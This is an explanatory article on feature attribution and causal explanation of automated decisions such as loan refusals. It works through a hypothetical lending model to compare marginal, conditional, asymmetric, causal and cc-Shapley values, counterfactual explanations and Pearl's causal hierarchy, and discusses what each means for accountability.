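# Causal discovery and causal explanations of automated decisions: when correlation-based attributions are not enough for accountability

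## What makes an explanation of an automated decision causal?

An automated decision is a decision about a person made entirely or largely by a computer model, such as whether to give someone a loan or a job interview. Developers usually use machine learning to fit these models to past cases, and the resulting models can be too complex for anyone to understand. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why a model produced a given output. Its best-known methods score each input by how much it contributed to the output. A causal explanation has to meet a stricter test, because it must identify something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. The difference between these scores and a causal explanation matters most when someone has to answer for the decision.

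Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan. She may ask which facts on her application lowered her score, or what would have had to be different for the bank to say yes. She may also ask what in her own life or in the bank's conduct led to the refusal, such as a period out of work or the bank's choice to judge people by their savings. "Your savings were too low" answers some of these questions well and others poorly, though it can seem to answer all of them.

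A hypothetical lending market illustrates the difference numerically. It has two equally common groups, A = −1 and A = +1. Employment length E depends partly on group: E = 0.5A plus normally distributed noise, which represents everything else that affects it. Savings S depend on employment: S = 0.8E plus separate noise. The noise has variance 0.75 for E and 0.36 for S, which brings the variance of each variable to 1, so a value of −1 means one standard deviation below average. The bank's model receives E and S but not A. Its score equals S, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0. The applicant has E = −1 and S = −1, so she scores −1 and the bank refuses her.

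### Scores for inputs

A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one output of a model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines additive attributions as those whose scores sum to a fixed total, such as the model's prediction. The leading method is SHAP, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) counts among the most widely used explanation methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together.

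The rule lets the players join one at a time, credits each with whatever the total rises by on joining, and averages that credit over every possible order. For player i among a set N of n players it comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here T is a set of players who have already joined, and v(T) is what they earn on their own. According to MathWorld's *Shapley Value*, the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in T come before i in a random order. For example, suppose a lender gives 10 points to applicants with both a steady job and decent savings, and nothing to anyone else. Whichever of the two inputs joins first adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each gets 5 on average. With twenty inputs there are over a million possible sets, so software usually estimates these values.

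The case for this rule rests on a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017. They proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions at once: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every set. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given. A bank's model has no output for "savings known, employment unknown", so somebody must choose a value function to fill in the missing inputs. When inputs are as closely correlated as E and S, different choices give different scores.

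### What would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that the bank instead tell the applicant which values led to the refusal. The bank would also give her a nearby set of values for which the model would have approved the loan, with everything else in her file held constant. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. For the applicant with S = −1, a counterfactual explanation is that savings of 0 would have got her the loan.

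Which changes count as "nearby" depends on how distance is measured, so the choice of measure affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that scores law students from their grade average, their result on the LSAT admission test and their race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT result of 18.3. With plain squared distance, one version of the method raised this student to an average score by changing the grade average to 8.4, far outside the range of real grades. With a distance adjusted for how widely each input varies, the method kept the grade average at 2.7 and changed the LSAT result to 34.9.

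The method uses no causal knowledge of the world, as its inventors acknowledge. They compare it to explaining a belief. If someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, the trust would disappear if the person had a different star sign, and this explains the trust whether or not star signs affect anything. They also defend changing one value at a time on practical grounds. Applicants often want to check their files for mistakes, and correcting a mistyped income changes nothing else about the person. A causal model linking all the inputs would be hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. This defence is fair for checking records, but weaker for someone who plans to earn more, since earning more usually changes other things too.

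### Seeing, doing, imagining

Working out what else changes requires a structural causal model, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four parts: background variables whose values are set outside the model, the variables of interest, a function that computes each variable of interest from its direct causes and background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The lending market is already such a model, and its background variables are the noise terms and the coin toss that settles A.

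A causal graph leaves out the equations and records only which variables depend directly on which. Here the graph is A → E → S → score. Its arrows run from direct causes to effects and never form a cycle. Most of the graph's content is in the missing arrows. For example, the absence of an arrow from A to S represents the claim that group affects savings only through employment.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's own formula with the constant x and leaving the rest alone. A counterfactual is about one particular case, so it also requires working out that case's noise term. Suppose we ask whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had been employed for longer, at E = +1. Her actual employment predicts savings of 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, but her savings are −1, so her personal noise term is −0.2. If we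 keep that term and set E to +1, her savings become 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bank would have lent. The counterfactual explanation above held all other inputs fixed, whereas this calculation also changes every variable that depends on employment.

Pearl sorts questions into three levels according to how much of this machinery they need.

| Level | Kind of question | In the lending market | Answer |
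|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What should I expect of one variable on learning another? | How long has someone with savings of +1 typically been employed? | About 0.8 |
| Doing | What happens if somebody sets a variable? | What would average employment length be if a donor brought everyone's savings to +1? | 0, as before |
| Imagining | What would have happened in this case? | Would the applicant have got the loan with E = +1? | Yes, with savings of 0.6 |

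Large savings are good evidence that someone has held a job for a long time, but giving people money does not lengthen their employment history. When used to learn about the world, a bank's model starts at the level of seeing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases with known outcomes, at that level.

More data of the same kind generally cannot answer a question at the next level. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with an invented drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not take it. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors in the example give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. The treated patients therefore already have good odds of survival before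 they take the drug.

A randomised trial would expose that drug, because a trial is an intervention, but it would leave questions about individuals open. Suppose that in a trial of another treatment, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. The trial's figures are the same in both cases, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without the treatment in the second. Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that experiments can't settle such questions because nobody can rerun an experiment on treated people to see how they would have fared untreated.

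These cases are typical, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with their Causal Hierarchy Theorem. If a structural causal model were drawn at random, the probability that its lower-level facts would fix all its facts at a higher level is zero. The theorem concerns data without assumptions, and they stress that it does not rule out causal inference. With a causal graph, some questions about interventions can be answered from observational data. In the lending market, 91% of people with E = +1 get a loan, and 91% of the whole population would get one if E were set to +1 for everyone. The two figures agree because employment (E) is linked to savings only through its own effect on them. We know this from the graph, and the same data would fit other graphs.

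Even then, a population figure can mislead about an individual applicant. Setting everyone's employment length to the average, E = 0, would result in half of them getting a loan. But with that employment length, this applicant would have had savings of −0.2, and the bank would still have refused her.

### Faithful to the model or faithful to the world

On the interventionist view of causation, which Pearl shares with the philosopher James Woodward, a cause is something one could change from outside to change its effect. A statement about a bank's software can therefore be fully causal, since a model's inputs cause its score. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, note that structural causal models can describe both AI systems and physical systems. They adopt the philosopher David Lewis's idea that explaining an event means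 giving information about its causal history. The causal history of a refusal includes the software's processing and, before that, events in the applicant's life.

An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model, naming what made a difference inside the model, or faithful to the world, naming what made a difference in the process that produced the person's data. In the example, the two kinds of explanation disagree about employment length. If S is held at −1, the score stays at −1 whatever employment length is entered into the model. In the world, though, a longer job would have got her the loan. An adviser who told her that her work history had nothing to do with the refusal would be describing the bank's software accurately but would be wrong about how she came to be refused.

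Researchers in explainable AI usually call an explanation faithful when it reflects what drove the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, because an explanation can persuade a reader and still miss what drove the output. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing measures of faithfulness differ so much that the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

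Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of an accurate model need not be an explanation of the world. One of their examples is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images. The explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels for left and right, which happened to differ between the sources of the positive and negative images. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had been faithful to the networks throughout, but they gave no indication that the markers were any less relevant than the lungs.

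Better testing catches that sort of error, but Oh and Jin's argument also applies to models that make no errors. They imagine two models that both match the phenomenon on every possible input, though only one is built the way the phenomenon is. Both models are perfectly accurate, and their explanations are perfectly faithful, so neither measure can show which model has the right structure. Oh and Jin also consider an obvious solution, constraining the model in advance with causal assumptions. They grant that its explanation may then describe the world, but that description would come from the assumptions.

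The argument is about science, but it also applies to lending. "The score is savings" describes the bank's model completely and faithfully. The description would be just as complete if staying in a job for a long time did not increase savings, and people with savings found it easier to stay in work.

"Faithfulness" has another meaning in causal discovery, which is easy to confuse with these. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume that every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. They call this the "faithfulness assumption". Suppose a long job raised savings through wages and lowered them by the same amount through more expensive habits. E and S would then be uncorrelated even though E causes S by two routes. The assumption rules out such coincidences. It concerns how data relate to a graph and has no bearing on whether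 an explanation describes a bank's model correctly.

### Testing causal claims

A bank can rerun its model on an applicant's file as often as it likes, changing one value and reading off the new score, but a doctor cannot do the same for the patient who died. For the software, questions at the level of imagining are therefore about as easy to answer as questions at the level of seeing. Oh and Jin report a test of this kind on DeGrave's networks, in which swapping the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. But a model with many inputs has too many combinations to test them all, some combinations describe people who could not exist, and the bank holds the software, while the applicant seldom does.

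Claims about the world cannot be tested by rerunning events. Nobody can rerun the applicant's last ten years with a steadier job, and no bank will assign careers at random to measure their effect on savings. These claims have to rest on observational data and assumptions about the causal graph.

Ordinary readers of an explanation move from claims about the model to claims about the world without noticing. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She expects that an income of $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she could reapply at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and with a complicated model the advice may no longer hold. The bank could quickly check this by running the model on her expected age, income and balance. But rerunning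 the model cannot show whether a higher income would actually lead her to save $5,000 a year, because that depends on her life outside the model.

### Answering for a decision

Accountability means having to answer for a decision, justify it and put it right. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) describe explanation as one of several tools for this. They point out that explaining takes time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. They find that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. In law, that knowledge usually serves to assign blame and compensate for an injury.

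They think an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. All three concern how a decision-maker got from inputs to a conclusion. Answering them for an automated decision requires faithfulness to the model, which is the easier kind to achieve and does much to hold the bank accountable for what it did. If the applicant complains that the bank used her employment record against her, rerunning the model a few times with that record changed will show that it did not.

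Justifying the decision can require more. The bank in the example refuses 67% of group −1 and 33% of group +1, although its model never receives A. The formula for the score doesn't explain this gap. The arrows from A to E and from E to S, which are outside the software, do. Whether the bank should be held accountable for a gap that arises this way is a separate question, and partly a moral and legal one.

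## What do attributions based on correlations get wrong?

Shapley values depend on the value function, which fills in missing inputs, and two rules for doing so dominate. Marginal Shapley values draw the missing inputs from everyone in the market, ignoring any link to the known inputs. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. If T is the set of known inputs, x is the applicant's file and X is the file of a random person, the two value functions are

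$$v_{\text{marginal}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

where f is the model and $\bar T$ is the set of missing inputs. The two rules agree when the inputs are independent of one another and generally disagree otherwise.

### Blame for an input the model ignores

The applicant has E = −1 and S = −1, and her score is S. The two rules then differ only in the expected score when her employment length alone is known.

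| Known inputs | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| E only | 0 | −0.8 |
| S only | −1 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Under the marginal rule, E adds nothing whether it joins first or second, so it gets 0 and S gets −1. Under the conditional rule, E lowers the expected score by 0.8 when it joins first, because people with her employment length have average savings of −0.8. It adds nothing when it joins second, so its average is −0.4. S lowers the expected score by 1 when it joins first and by 0.2 when it joins second, for an average of −0.6. Both pairs of scores sum to −1, as they should, but the conditional pair attributes 40% of that total to an input the model doesn't use.

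This happens in general. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for linear models with two standardised inputs. The attribution to an input that the model ignores is half the correlation between the inputs, times the other input's weight, times the ignored input's value. Here, that is 0.4 × 1 × (−1) = −0.4. The theorem behind Shapley values does not rule this out, because its conditions apply to the value function, and E changes the conditional value function even though the model ignores E.

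Even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the choice of value function, as *Null importance* (2026) points out. A bank that wants to cite a zero as evidence that it ignored someone's work history has to say which value function it used. Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

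### Changing the file or changing the applicant

Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional rule and used the marginal one, which is much easier to compute, as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right method, and that researchers who tried to replace it with better estimates of the conditional rule were making SHAP worse.

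Their argument distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the software. We may not know how the real features affect one another, but the numbers entered certainly cause the output. If we set one of these numbers by intervention, do(X = x), it no longer depends on the person's real features, and the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is then exactly the marginal value function. The marginal rule therefore answers a causal question about the model without requiring a causal graph of the world.

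The software now largely follows this view. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default. The SHAP software calls these values "interventional", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the intervention only changes an entry in the applicant's file. A clerk could carry it out by typing in a different employment length, which would leave the applicant's savings unchanged. If she had really been employed for longer, her savings would have been higher too.

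The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on people who could not exist. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes in age and whether someone has a driving licence, and the rule may create licensed drivers too young to drive. In the lending market, the rule pairs the applicant's employment length with everyone's savings. About 2% of the market has savings above +2, but among people with her employment length fewer than two in a million do. A model as simple as "the score is savings" still works on such files. A complex model may have had none like them in its training data, so its output for them can be arbitrary, yet it still counts towards her attribution scores. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of thin data and poor extrapolation, which developers can often partly fix. That seems right, but until they fix it, a bank's explanation of a refusal may depend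 partly on the model's output for applicants the bank will never have.

Rozenfeld reports that Chen and colleagues proposed keeping both rules, using the marginal rule to be "true to the model" and the conditional rule to be "true to the data". The conditional score of −0.4 reflects the fact that a short employment history is evidence of low savings. But evidence, unlike causation, is symmetrical, so the conditional scores would be the same if savings caused employment length and the correlation stayed at 0.8.

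Rozenfeld shows that the conditional rule averages the scores from the two possible causal directions instead of choosing one. If E causes S, one way of building the causal graph into Shapley values gives E −0.8 and S −0.2. If S causes E, it gives them 0 and −1. The conditional scores can therefore match the correlations in the data without matching what causes what. The conditional rule is reasonable for someone who wants to predict an applicant's score from her employment length, but it explains neither what the bank's software did nor how she came to have low savings.

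### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

The marginal rule can establish which inputs a model uses. People often also want to learn from an attribution which facts are relevant to the outcome the model predicts, such as default or disease. Correlations can mislead them about this even when the model is perfect and uses every input it should.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified world, the glucose reading is

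$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise}$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. Fifteen per cent of patients have it, breakfasts average 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes have nothing to do with each other, but both raise glucose. Glucose is therefore a collider, a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed makes those causes look related.

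Suppose the reading is 135. After a 60 g breakfast, a healthy patient would average 109 and a diabetic one 149. The reading is closer to 149, so it is about 11 times as likely if the patient has diabetes, and the probability of diabetes rises from 15% to 66%. After a 110 g breakfast, the averages are 129 and 169. The reading is now close to the healthy average, and the probability of diabetes falls to 0.07%. A model that predicts diabetes from the reading and the breakfast size should make this adjustment, because the large breakfast explains the high reading.

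An attribution based on correlations can mislead the person who interprets it. For the patient with the 110 g breakfast, the probability of diabetes would be 37% given only the glucose reading and still 15% given only the breakfast. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is the average of its contribution when it is added first, which is 0, and its contribution when it is added second, which is −37 percentage points. Breakfast therefore gets about −18 points, while glucose gets about +3.5. The large breakfast seems to have protected the patient from diabetes, and someone who took this as advice would eat even more before the next test.

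Breakfast is what statisticians call a suppressor. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by letting the model remove noise from another input. Lending data could contain suppressors too. Suppose careless borrowers pay their bills late, and so do careful borrowers whose employers pay wages late. A model given data on both bills and wages would predict a lower risk of default for someone with late bills if her wages also came late. An attribution would then count her late wages in her favour, even though being paid late doesn't make anyone a safer borrower.

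### Scoring inputs one at a time

An obvious remedy is to score each input by how much it shifts the expected outcome, ignoring the other inputs. This correctly gives breakfast a score of zero.

But some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses worth −1 or +1, and the outcome is Y = X₁·X₂. Knowing one toss does not help predict Y, so each input scores zero on its own, although the two together determine Y. (Martin and Haufe use the same product with values of 0 and 1, but the example then fails because learning that X₁ = 0 already fixes Y at 0.) Scoring inputs one at a time also makes the earlier mistake worse. In the lending market, employment length would get −0.8, twice its conditional Shapley value, even though the score being explained does not depend on it.

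### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's solution keeps the other inputs but treats them differently. When their method scores an input, it observes that input's value as usual, but sets the inputs that have already joined from outside. They call the result cc-Shapley, for "causal context":

$$\phi^{cc}_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i, do(X_T)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T)]\Bigr)$$

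The weights are still the ordinary Shapley weights, but the other inputs enter differently. If somebody sets the glucose reading to 135 from outside, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast can no longer explain it away. The probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate, and breakfast scores 0. Glucose keeps its score of +3.5 points. Breakfast has no causes in the graph, so setting it changes the prediction in the same way as observing it, and the model's gain from information about breakfast now counts towards glucose.

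The same reasoning works for any graph. An intervention removes the arrows into a variable, so it cannot create the false link that comes from observing a collider. Martin and Haufe prove that an input's cc-Shapley value is zero if the graph implies that the input is independent of the outcome.

Ordinary Shapley values for this patient sum to −15 points, the difference between the average risk of 15% and the patient's own risk of almost zero. The corrected cc-Shapley values sum to +3.5 points, which has the wrong sign. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their scores need not add up, because the method treats the input being scored differently from the rest, which they consider unavoidable. Intervening on the scored input as well would give glucose a score of zero, since a glucose reading does not cause diabetes. They find that most other graph-based Shapley values either give glucose zero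 or still credit breakfast. Glucose's nonzero score also shows that cc-Shapley measures how informative an input is, after removing associations that only appear because of a collider, rather than the input's causal effect.

In a second invented example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make it look protective because two blood measurements in the model are colliders. The cc-Shapley values correctly show that it raises the risk. Martin and Haufe also used real data on proteins in cells to predict the level of one protein from seven others. One protein with a slight positive association with the target got mixed or negative Shapley values, while its cc-Shapley values stayed positive. The protein result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct scores for real cells.

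The method needs a causal graph that covers both the inputs and the outcome and omits no common causes. Given the graph, one can usually estimate the equations by fitting each variable to its direct causes. The method also requires a lot of computation, because each input needs two fitted models for every set of other inputs. Its use for accountability is limited because the method's scores describe the outcome itself. A bank could use them to learn which facts are informative about default, but an applicant would not learn how the bank's model had reached her score.

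### Tests with known answers

It is hard to tell whether an attribution is wrong with real data, so researchers build artificial data in which they know which inputs carry information. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of eight by eight pixels in two classes. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good classifier uses the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left, so the upper right pixels are suppressors. The study trained linear classifiers, which became almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong, and checked which pixels each explanation method highlighted.

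Most popular methods gave the upper right corner substantial importance even when the signal was strong. These included a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations; LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case; and permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy. Some methods, including permutation importance, gave the suppressor pixels more weight than the lower left corner, which contained signal and no distraction. LIME and permutation importance ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

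A companion paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), derives exact scores for a problem with two inputs, one informative and one a suppressor. It shows that marginal and conditional Shapley values both credit the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. Counterfactual explanations of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed also change the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs does not fix this, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input.

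A few methods passed both tests, including the "pattern" method, which scores an input by its covariance with the model's output, and FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a single input. Both assess inputs one at a time, so they would miss a product like X₁·X₂. The tests could not reveal this weakness because the artificial data were linear and contained no such products.

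Results on harder data are mixed. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the informative part of each image was a tetromino, a shape made of four squares. Popular methods failed to highlight the shapes consistently, and sometimes did worse than edge detectors, which find outlines in an image without using the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) takes a linear approximation of the model around one case and converts its weights much like the pattern method does. On a benchmark that includes non-linear tasks, this correction reduced the credit given to suppressors and consistently outperformed the other methods tested.

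Whether SHAP failed these tests depends on what it is meant to do. The tests required an important input to be statistically associated with the outcome. But the classifiers did use the upper right corner, so a method that gave it zero importance would misdescribe them. Wilming, Budding and colleagues also distinguish between the inputs a model uses and the inputs associated with the outcome. They worry that readers will assume an important input has something to do with the outcome. They imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model uses sex to adjust the marker, and a clinician who sees that sex was important may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

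### Rankings that change with the training run

Many reports skip the scores and simply list a model's inputs in order of overall importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no such ranking can have three properties at once when inputs are correlated:

- It is faithful, meaning that if a model relies more on one input than on another, the ranking puts that input higher.
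- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every model that the training process could have produced.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair and allows no ties.

The theorem requires only that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. To prove it, suppose the bank trains its model twice, and the first version relies mainly on savings and the second mainly on employment length. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, say savings above employment length. If the ranking is also stable, it must be the same for both versions, so it is wrong about the second.

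The condition often holds because correlated inputs can substitute for each other. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. When two inputs are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use supplies most of the information they share, so the other has less left to contribute. If the two are equally informative and training is partly random, each ranks higher half the time. The problem disappears if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training method is built to favor one of the inputs.

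The instability also shrinks when one input is clearly more informative. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, a modest difference in the two inputs' true effects was enough to stop the order from changing between training runs, but with a correlation of 0.99, even a large difference was not enough. The exact threshold in between is uncertain because the paper reports two contradictory sets of results for a correlation of 0.9. Caraker and colleagues found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also extend the proof to conditional Shapley values when the two inputs have equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph. Their experiments do not test this extension because they used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode.

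Under the theorem, a faithful and complete ranking of inputs can still exist for the particular model that refused the applicant. But the bank would be wrong to present that ranking as a fact about what matters in lending, because retraining the model on the same data might reverse it. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that are equally important on average. The averaged scores describe the training process more accurately, but they may not describe the model that refused her.

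### Describing and debugging a model

Marginal Shapley values are still a sound way to describe what a model does. If an input has a non-zero marginal value for even one applicant, the model uses that input. Conditional values can be non-zero even for an input the model ignores, as Janzing and colleagues prove with a model that copies its first input and ignores a second, identical one. A marginal value of zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores an input, because the input's contributions can cancel out for a particular person when they are averaged over the different orders in which inputs are added. A bank that wants to show that its model ignores employment length should check the values for many applicants or rerun the model with different lengths.

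Attributions can also alert developers to a possible problem with a model, as they did with the chest X-ray networks that relied on laterality markers, but developers need to investigate further. *Feature salience* (2026) considers image classifiers whose attributions highlight a watermark. The model may be using the watermark as a shortcut because it happened to appear more often in one class. Or the model may have learned to subtract the watermark so that it can use the rest of the image, in which case the watermark is a suppressor and the model may be working well. Attributions alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Testing the classifier on images without the watermark can help, because a model that relied on a shortcut should do worse. In the study, classifiers trained on images where the watermark was unrelated to the class did equally well without it.

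## How can a causal graph be built into feature attribution?

Marginal Shapley values give the applicant's employment length no credit, because the bank's model ignores it. Conditional values give it −0.4 whether or not employment affects savings. To find out how a short employment history contributed to the refusal, we need a score that depends on what causes what. Suppose for now that we know the causal graph. Researchers have used causal graphs to restrict the order in which inputs are added, change the value function, and give credit to the graph's arrows instead of its variables.

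### Letting causes join first

An ordinary Shapley value puts equal weight on every order of joining. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose the weights:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr]$$

Here π is an order of joining, the weights w(π) sum to 1, and v is the conditional value function. The analyst builds in a causal graph by giving zero weight to any order in which an effect joins before its cause. If employment length E causes savings S, only the order "E, then S" remains. E lowers the expected score by 0.8 and S lowers it by the remaining 0.2, so the attribution is (−0.8, −0.2).

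The scores still add up to the model's output, but they lose symmetry, which requires equal credit for two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs. Frye and colleagues think giving up symmetry is often worthwhile. If one input is an exact copy of its cause, under symmetry the two must share the credit equally, and an analyst may prefer to credit only the cause.

The asymmetric Shapley value method explains the model's output and works with whatever part of the causal graph the analyst knows. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, race and native country to be added before the other eight inputs, and left the order otherwise free. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours,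 which in turn predict income.

The choice of order can also create differences in attribution between equally informative inputs. In another test, a model had to detect a seizure from 178 successive measurements of brain activity taken over one second. Seizures last much longer than a second, so no part of the recording is systematically more informative than another, and ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. When earlier measurements were added first, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The early measurements received more credit because of their place in the order, since measurements from step 26 onward could add little to the prediction once the earlier ones were included.

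An analyst can also reverse the rule and let effects join before their causes. S then gets the full −1, and E gets zero because it adds nothing once savings are known. Frye and colleagues used a version of this on invented university admissions data, letting the applicant's department join before gender. Gender scored zero when it affected admission only through the choice of department, and more than zero when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals.

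### Setting the inputs instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

The known inputs are now set by intervention, and the missing inputs follow the resulting distribution. The SHAP software's "interventional" values intervene on the applicant's file, but here the intervention is on her actual circumstances, so a change in her employment also changes her savings.

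If E causes S, setting E to −1 lowers the expected score to −0.8, just as observing it does under the conditional rule, so the attribution is again (−0.4, −0.6). If S causes E, setting E does not change savings, so E gets 0 and S gets −1. The attribution is the same if E and S are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, such as family wealth.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when the input's own entry changes and the missing inputs keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the missing inputs respond. When E joins first, changing its entry to −1 has no direct effect, and the whole −0.8 comes from the resulting fall in savings. The −0.4 for employment is therefore entirely indirect, and the −0.6 for savings is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values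 contain only direct effects.

One example with real data is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each of two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 °C. Marginal Shapley values attributed the two predictions to temperature in almost the same way. Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both, reflecting that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

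Such a method can use a partial causal order instead of a complete graph. The analyst supplies this order, which may leave several inputs in one group with no order among them. For each such group, the analyst also says whether the inputs are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. Setting one input changes the others in its group only if they affect one another. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this information.

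### One applicant, three possible graphs

The table gives the attributions to (E, S) for the refused applicant under three graphs. In every cell, the model's score is S, the correlation between E and S is 0.8, and the two attributions sum to −1.

| Method | E causes S | S causes E | Hidden common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Conditional | (−0.4, −0.6) | (−0.4, −0.6) | (−0.4, −0.6) |
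| Asymmetric | (−0.8, −0.2) | (0, −1) | (−0.4, −0.6) |
| Causal | (−0.4, −0.6) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The data and the model are the same in every column, so any differences between columns in the bottom two rows come from the graph. An auditor couldn't determine whether the applicant's employment should get an attribution of −0.4 or zero, however much lending data of this kind or access to the bank's software they had. If the bank has drawn its arrow backwards, its causal attribution will be wrong, and the scores won't reveal the error.

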